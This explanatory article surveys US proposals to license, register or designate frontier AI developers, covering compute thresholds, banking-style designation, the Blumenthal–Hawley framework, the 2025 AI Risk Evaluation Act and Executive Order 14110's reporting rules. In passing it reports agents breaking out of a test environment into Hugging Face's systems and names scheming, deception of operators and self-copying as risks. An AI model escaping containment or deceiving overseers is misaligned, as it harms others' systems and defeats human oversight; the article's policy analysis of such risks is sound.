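# United States proposals to license or designate the largest frontier AI developers

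## What licensing, registration and designation mean

Since 2023, US lawmakers and officials have proposed rules aimed only at the few companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Regulators and the industry call these frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. The first proposal was a federal licence, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward in September 2023. Federal duties to report large training runs and state laws in California, New York and Illinois followed. The latest proposals are the bills before Congress in late 2026, some of which would introduce audits and orders to stop.

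US law already has a system for supervising private companies whose failure would hurt everyone else. It developed around the largest banks and is the natural comparison for the AI proposals. Some resemble it closely, while others did at first but later lost their more burdensome requirements.

### The three terms

Under a licensing rule, a company may not train a model, or may not release it, until a public authority gives permission. A driving licence works the same way, since a candidate who fails the test may not drive. Licensing is burdensome because the authority can refuse permission, and because waiting for a decision delays the company even when the authority approves.

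Registration is much lighter. The company tells a public authority who it is or what it is training, and then carries on. Someone in the US who buys a drone weighing more than 250 grams gives the Federal Aviation Administration a name and address, pays a small fee and gets a number to put on the aircraft; nobody at the agency decides whether this person ought to own a drone. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing for strict limits on the most capable systems, contains an AI version. Companies operating in the US would enter every training run estimated above 10^25 operations in a database that a federal agency maintains. (The essay pairs this with a halt on runs above 10^27, which is a different kind of rule altogether.)

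Designation places a named company under heavier supervision because of its importance, either by an official decision or because the company crosses a size threshold. For example, once a city preservation commission designates a building as a landmark, the owner needs approval for changes that a neighbour can make freely. Designation determines only which companies the heavier rules cover. Those rules could require a licence, or little more than an annual report.

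The European Union already designates AI models, regardless of the company's overall size. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider successfully contests the classification. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision.

The threshold in such a rule shows which models the rule covers, but very little about how strict the rule is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. One of the four would prohibit training above 10^25 operations. Two others would start licensing or monitoring at 10^25 and prohibit nothing below 10^27.

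### Training compute

Most of the US thresholds are set in training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, usually on numbers with a decimal point, which is why the common abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler's example is the Nvidia A100, a processor with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^26 in a week would take more than half a million of them.

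For many language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include it in an annex on estimating compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Running backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change takes about four.

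Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations

That is just over 10^26, the threshold in most of the American laws and bills. The Commission's annex has a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. With its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, with half of that achieved), the same run would take 25,000 chips a little over three months.

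Parameter count alone would be a poor guide. One anonymous model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The shortcut works for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the full parameter count gives too high a figure. The estimates can also be imprecise. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. With that tolerance, the true figure in the worked example could be anywhere from about 0.74 × 10^26 to 1.37 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. Most frontier developers will be far from the threshold, but a company that wanted to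 stay just under it would have some leeway.

Deciding which computing to count is harder. The Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even for data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments. When a smaller model is trained on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation, it also excludes the larger model's training. *Keep the Future Human* would count that training. A distilled model could therefore fall far below a threshold under the first definition and above it under the second.

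Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That argument was fair in 2024 but is weaker now that developers use substantial computing power for reinforcement learning after the main run. Even then, they cited estimates that such later improvements could be equivalent to increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold.

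The best reason to use compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms and most universities. And it bears some relation to capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) predicted that a model's error in guessing the next token falls as a power of compute. With the exponent given there, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 12%. Small drops in this error have tended to go with large gains in what models can do.

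Still, training compute is only loosely related to risk. Some models that took enormous compute are harmless, some that took little could be dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler accept this and conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to bring models to the regulator's attention, while tests of each model should determine what safeguards it needs. Sara Hooker, a critic to whom they reply, doubted in 2024 that compute was a good enough proxy for risk and expected thresholds to go out of date quickly. Her concern about outdated thresholds is reasonable, because compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer ten times below a threshold reaches it in about 20 months. A filter can still work if someone keeps adjusting it, but this growth is a bigger problem for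 a fixed statutory threshold that triggers heavy duties.

Heim and Koessler list external verification among compute's advantages, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used. In practice, regulators have relied on companies' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime with an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every run.

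### The banking model

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after a financial crisis in which the government rescued companies it was afraid to let fail. Under the Act, a company can come under heavier supervision in two ways.

Large banks come under stricter rules automatically, without an official having to find that a particular bank is dangerous. The law as Congress first wrote it covered any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in total assets. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, required these companies to hold more capital against losses, undergo stress tests and keep a written plan for their orderly failure.

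Insurers, asset managers and other "nonbank" financial companies are covered only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates them. The Act created the Council, a panel of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Under the legal test, restated in a Federal Register notice (2026), at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, must find that a company's financial distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets its standards. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, and most of the industry call such a company a "systemically important financial institution", or SIFI.

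Both routes have since narrowed. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets and left the Federal Reserve discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, was in that range when it collapsed in March 2023. In response, regulators proposed treating banks above $100 billion more like the largest banks, as Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) describes.

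The Council has used its general power to designate four nonbank companies, none of which is still designated. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. GE Capital sold most of its lending business, and the Council lifted its designation in June 2016. MetLife sued, and a federal judge struck down its designation in March 2016, partly because the Council had refused to weigh the costs to the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. The Council lifted AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018. It has made no new designations since, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the last one was over a decade ago.

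The statute has hardly changed in this respect, but the Council's guidance on how it will use its power has changed with each administration. In 2019 the Council committed to first try to fix risky activities across the whole market, and to designate a company only if that failed and a cost-benefit analysis had been done. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped those commitments. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring them, according to US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

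The proposal would also raise the threshold for what counts as a threat. The 2023 test was whether events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity, while the new test is whether the damage to the wider economy would be "severe". Before designating a company, the Council would also have to estimate how likely the company is to fall into financial distress and tell it what it could do to avoid designation. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the path to designation as longer and narrower. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) says it would become "all but impossible" for the Federal Reserve to take such companies under its supervision.

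At the Council's meeting on 15 July, members heard a briefing on the public comments on the proposed guidance and were still working toward a final text, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026), which covers the next meeting on 29 September, mentions votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance.

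An AI bill modeled on banking regulation could use an automatic threshold or let regulators designate companies by decision, and the two methods have had different histories. Loosening the automatic threshold took an act of Congress, and the largest banks are still covered. The power to designate by decision remains in law, but a lawsuit, a restructuring and a change of administration ended every designation made under it.

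### Five questions for each proposal

"Bank-like" oversight can mean almost anything until someone breaks it into parts. Five questions do most of that work.

1. Who selects the firm, and by what test? Banking law measures the whole company, by its assets. A compute threshold measures one model, which is why some AI laws add a test of the company's size, such as California's $500 million in annual revenue, and why the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, sorts developers into three tiers.

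2. Is permission needed before training or release? A bank needs a charter before it takes its first deposit, but no official approves each loan. An AI licence could likewise attach to the company once, or to every new model, and the second is far more demanding.

3. Is there a standing supervisor with access? Federal Reserve examiners see the largest banks' confidential records throughout the year. An agency that receives a safety document and files it is doing something else, even if the document is a good one.

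4. Who pays for it? The Federal Reserve charges the largest bank holding companies, and would charge any designated nonbank, a yearly assessment to cover the cost of supervising them. An office that lives on annual appropriations can lose its staff without anyone repealing the law.

5. Who can order a stop? If a large bank holding company or a designated nonbank poses a "grave threat" to financial stability, the Federal Reserve can, with a two-thirds vote of the Council, make it end an activity or, as a last resort, sell assets. A fine comes after the harm, and a company with enough revenue can treat it as a cost of doing business.

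## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of 2023 and its 2025 successor

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* quotes him as saying the agency could also "take that license away", which would let it stop a company that was already operating. GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest language models, and that he counted OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

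According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who backed a new agency at the same hearing included Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Less than four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley had their own licensing framework.

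### The research case for licensing

In between, a group of 24 researchers and lawyers published the fullest early account of how licensing might work. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being listed did not commit anyone to every claim. (Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds a year later, is on the list.)

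They argued that a frontier model can escape ordinary regulation in several ways. It may acquire a dangerous ability that its developer neither expected nor found in testing. Once the public can use the model, the developer struggles to prevent misuse. If someone steals, leaks or openly releases it, other people can bypass its safeguards. Penalties after the event are a poor remedy for such large harms, so the group wanted government involved earlier.

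"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, proposed starting with safety standards that government, companies and outside experts would write together and revise often. Registration and reporting would then show regulators who was training what. To make companies comply, a government could encourage voluntary certification, give a supervisory authority the power to investigate and fine, or require a licence. The paper argued that certification alone was unlikely to be enough. It reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate.

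A licence could apply at two points. A deployment licence, like drug approval, would require a developer to show that a new model met the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply before training, and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run. Development licences are rarer, but the US already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who hold certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because a company can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, long before release.

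They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that no general-purpose model yet appeared to have abilities dangerous enough to justify it. They suggested, for example, exempting every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone at 2023 prices.

### The framework of September 2023

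Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. The copy of *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, has five paragraphs, the first of which covers licensing.

The 2023 framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category extends well beyond the frontier, since a small firm selling face-matching software to shops could need a licence. The framework also covers GPT-4, which was already on sale, although Anderljung and colleagues had advised two months earlier against including such models.

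To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting. These programmes govern the company's conduct without requiring its models to achieve any particular result. An inspector could confirm that a testing programme exists and that staff follow it, but the framework sets no level of danger at which a licence would be refused.

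The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) says an independent third party would conduct these audits, but the framework's text gives that power to the body itself. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, and state attorneys general might get authority to enforce the same rules. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, and it would report on technological developments and AI's effects on employment.

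The other four paragraphs would apply with or without a licence. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about training data and accuracy, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents. Consumers would get notice when an AI system makes a decision about them and would have a right to human review.

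The framework's largest gap is that it sets no threshold for "sophisticated", in operations, revenue or any other measure. A company with a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have told from the text whether it needed a licence. Companies also could not tell when to apply. Altman's remarks concerned systems, but the framework refers to companies and leaves open whether one licence would cover everything a developer makes or each new model would need its own. If each model needed its own, a developer that updates its models every month would have to file a dozen applications a year instead of a single one.

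It is also unclear whether developers would need the licence before training or before release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) shows how much detail a working system needs. Under one arrangement it describes, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The framework lacks this detail. It also does not mention revocation, which Altman had asked for, or identify a source of funding for the oversight body.

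### Objections to licensing

Many critics expect licences to protect the companies that already lead the market. A large developer can pay lawyers and wait several months for a decision, while a start-up may run out of money. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, supported licensing but warned that excessive rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Anderljung and colleagues listed the same risk among the possible side effects of their own proposal.

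Their reply was to set the threshold high and subsidise compliance for smaller applicants. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford the paperwork. This works well for most start-ups, which would never reach the threshold, but less well for a challenger that has just caught up with the leaders and must wait for permission to compete with them. The reply does not apply to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which had no threshold and whose second category included many smaller firms.

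Regulatory capture is a related worry. If only the companies understand the technology, the regulator will depend on them and may come to share their view of it. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address one cause of capture, which is officials hoping for jobs in the industry. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested moving officials between posts and relying on independent experts. These measures are sensible but cannot supply knowledge the government lacks, so hiring matters more than ethics rules here.

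Two proposed licence conditions would amount to a ban on the open release of models above the threshold. Smith suggested that a licence could require a company to monitor what people ask a model and what it answers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. A company can do both if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can do neither once it has published the weights (a trained model's parameters), because anyone may have a copy.

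Supporters can answer that this is deliberate, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after publication. That is convincing for a model that would help people make a weapon, but much less so for one that has passed its tests. A licence could approve open release for models in a low-risk category and require continuing control only for the rest. Open models also create a loophole for any compute threshold, because one company could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it further until it was above. Anderljung and colleagues proposed minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute, which would close the loophole by regulating many more developers.

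The hardest objection is that AI regulators would lack accepted tests like those that let drug regulators refuse a medicine because it is ineffective or harmful. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI companies properly. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was at an early stage, and that even leading developers were finding new abilities in their models after release. Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she doubted one body could have the expertise to cover everything from self-driving cars to housing.

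Licensing companies for good practice, as the framework's four programmes do, avoids part of this difficulty. A regulator can check whether a company secures its model weights without knowing how dangerous the model is. But such a licence certifies the company's procedures, and the public might take it as a verdict on the model. Smith proposed investing heavily in better tests and making developers keep testing after release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University similarly holds that testing before deployment is important but misses some risks, so the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. These points favour a licence for security and testing practice, with incident reports, over one that depends on a single pass mark.

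In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, so an existing department could hardly create an AI licence under its general powers. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to legislate, which would largely resolve this problem, but Congress would still have to define "sophisticated" or tell the regulator how to define it.

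The free speech question is less settled. American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before posting the source code of an encryption program, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

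A legal defence of licensing AI models would probably rely on the reasoning in *Corley*, since the danger comes from what a model does when it runs. The speech objection is strongest against limits on publishing model weights, especially if officials have wide discretion and no deadline. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. A licensing law could include both, but the framework mentions neither. Anderljung and colleagues raised a political version of the same concern, that a government could use its control over models for narrow or corrupt ends.

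### Why no licensing bill followed

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, but the year ended without one. He and Hawley did not introduce a bill on frontier models until September 2025, and that bill had no licensing requirement.

The framework did not quickly become a bill, partly because it had put off definitions that a bill needs. A statute must say which models it covers, and any threshold would have given some companies a reason to oppose it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also made a new law less pressing, because it gave officials reports on the next generation of models without waiting for Congress. In 2024 other senators published a framework for extreme AI risks, while the Senate's AI roadmap left licensing out.

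The companies' position changed too. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. Licensing had lost its best-known supporter in the industry. By then the White House was warning that heavy regulation would help China, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was pressing for federal rules to replace differing state laws. Supporters of regulation had to spend their effort defending existing state laws.

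### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their second attempt, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the 2023 framework lacked. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law. This protects developers from a regulator who keeps widening the rules, but it also makes the threshold slow to change as training runs grow.

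The bill has no revenue test, and its definition of a covered developer includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, as well as anyone who takes steps to start training one. A ten-person start-up that downloaded an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and substantially modified it for use by hospitals would have the same duties as the company that trained the original. This is a drafting problem in a bill aimed at the largest developers, and it revives the objection about small firms that a high threshold was meant to answer.

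Covered developers would have to take part in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. Smith had suggested the department as one possible licensing agency because its National Laboratories have powerful computers and technical staff, and because it already handles nuclear secrets. On request, a developer would have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. Few regulators have such extensive access, and Federal Reserve examiners are perhaps the closest comparison.

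The programme would offer standardised and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers attacks on critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior" (a system deceiving its operators), and significant damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Government testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those expected from real attackers. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

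No one may deploy an advanced system without taking part in the evaluation program and providing the required information. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source release. Violating these duties or the deployment ban carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update said the fine would hurt even the largest companies, which seems doubtful at the minimum rate. A full year of violation would cost $365 million, or about 1.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $30 billion. The bill sets no maximum, so the deterrent effect would depend on how far fines exceeded the minimum. One week of fines, at least $7 million, would probably put the ten-person start-up out of business.

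The deployment ban does not cover a company's internal use of a model. A developer would still have to join the programme once it took steps to start a training run, and give the department information from then on, but it could use an unreleased model internally however it liked. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted development licences for this case. The gap looks more serious after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

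### How close the bill comes to a licence

The bill does not give the Energy Secretary the power to refuse permission. It bans deployment only if a developer has not taken part in testing or has not handed over what the department asked for, so a model could do terribly in every test and still be legal to sell. In the terms of the opening section, this is registration with compulsory testing. Biometric Update's description of the arrangement as "pre-market approvals" therefore goes too far.

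In practice the difference could be smaller. The bill does not define participation or set a date by which the department must finish testing. If officials counted a developer as participating only once their tests were complete, a slow test would hold up a release just as a refusal would. The developer could sue, but most would wait rather than risk fines of at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, notes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight but still calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one.

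The bill provides for that growth by requiring the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The plan would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would draw up options that could include nationalisation. The department would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The government would therefore make a recommendation on licensing, which the 2023 framework proposed, once it had test results. Waiting for those results is a reasonable response to the measurement problem, which was the best argument against licensing in 2023.

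The bill also drops the framework's independent oversight body, its role for state attorneys general and its right for injured people to sue. It defines incidents at length but does not require developers to report them, directly against Ho's advice. It provides no new money, so the department would have to find staff able to test the world's most advanced models within its existing budget. If it had too few, the programme would either delay releases or approve them with little scrutiny.

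### Status in late 2026

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no later action. The Hugging Face attack and public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees then brought the bill back into the news. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

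The day after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They did not call for licences, but they did ask for scrutiny of models before companies deploy them internally, which the 2025 bill would not guarantee.

The bill looks unlikely to pass for now. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasts until after the November election, so the bill cannot become law before the election unless the House returns early. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among members.

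Hawley has meanwhile taken up a different remedy, arguing at a hearing on 30 September that developers should pay for the harm their agents cause, like any manufacturer of a faulty product. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also rejected proposals to let AI companies help write their own rules. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal, at the same hearing, dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. The senators left without agreeing on what to do next.

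About a week later, Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to block offenders. The bill would not require developers to get permission or undergo an evaluation before releasing a model.

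## Federal reporting of large training runs, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, while senators were still discussing licences, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used an existing law to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs, their largest computing clusters and the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need the government's permission to train or release a model. The order created the only federal duty to report training runs that has taken effect, and that duty lasted less than 15 months.

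### What the order required

The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start collecting reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing American industry to supply the military. Companies had to report if they were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model that refused to help with a weapon still met the definition if it could help once someone removed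 its safeguards.

A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government published testing guidance, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The order did not expressly require companies to run these tests.

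Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford, would perform that many operations in a little over three weeks at half their peak speed. Anyone with a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power.

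A separate part of the order, based on the president's emergency economic powers, covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

### Why 10^26

The order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The most likely reason is that this was a little above the compute used to train the models then on sale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. At the rate compute was growing, the next generation of models would cross the threshold within a year or two, but companies would have nothing to report about the products they already sold. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the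 same figure as a possible exemption threshold that July, though nothing in the order shows that its drafters took it from them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Based on Epoch's estimates, the first public model above it was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, about four weeks after the reporting duty ended. The scheme therefore dealt mostly with plans and unfinished models. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, had already passed the lower threshold for biological models. Its training took about 10^24 operations, ten times that limit.

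The order made both figures temporary. It directed the Commerce Secretary to define the conditions that would replace them and to update those conditions regularly. Lawmakers later copied the number, mostly into statutes, where it is much harder to change.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, began with a one-off mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule that would have made the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

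1. A company checks whether it has done, or plans to do within six months, any training run above 10^26 operations, or whether it has acquired or will acquire a cluster above the computing threshold.

2. If so, it emails the bureau by the next quarterly date, which is the 15th of January, April, July or October.

3. The bureau sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them. If the answers are incomplete, it has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification, although it can ask for longer.

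4. The company keeps filing every quarter. Once it has nothing more to report, it must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop.

The questions would have covered the subjects listed in Biden's order, plus any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about national security risks. The order did not list this catch-all category, which would have let the bureau ask about almost anything relevant to a dangerous model.

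The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a foreign company training abroad. It had no revenue test and expressly covered universities and research centres. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and expected all the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies filed, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time, a trivial expense compared with that of a training run at this scale.

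| Trigger | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training run, mainly biological data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^23, through a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second |

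A cluster at the threshold would contain about 101,000 H100 chips, based on the European Commission's figure for that chip. At half its peak speed, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 23 days. The cluster reports would therefore have shown officials who could train a frontier model quickly, including companies that had not announced any plan to do so.

The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run, but it did not specify whether a company had to add the stages together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would be over the threshold if the stages counted as one run, but not if they counted as two.

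### What the government gained

Before the order, officials depended on what companies chose to tell them. In July 2023 leading developers had promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Prison is a more serious threat to a large developer than the fine, which is negligible for a company of that size.

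Under the proposed rule, the government could also learn about a model before its training began. A company that decided in March to begin a large run in September would have to tell the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau sent questions on 1 May, the company would have to answer by the end of the month, and officials would then have the summer to prepare for a more capable model or consider who might steal it. They could ask the company to change its plans, but the rule gave them no power to delay the run, even if the answers were alarming.

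Quarterly reporting also meant that a run might be over before notice was due. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would not have to notify anyone until 15 July. This was a weakness in a scheme meant to give early warning, and requiring companies to report within a few days of a decision would have fixed it.

The proposed rule relied on written answers and did not set up inspections, although the Defense Production Act allows inspections of records and premises. Banks also file quarterly reports on their finances, but examiners can check those reports against the bank's records. The developers' answers were confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence, so outside researchers could not check them and the public never learned what the January survey had found.

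### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Critics objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, to regulate a consumer technology. The Act's main powers have an obvious use in weapons production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how the president can make companies put government contracts first and can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Biden's order used neither power on AI developers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order combined this Cold War defence law with concerns about algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

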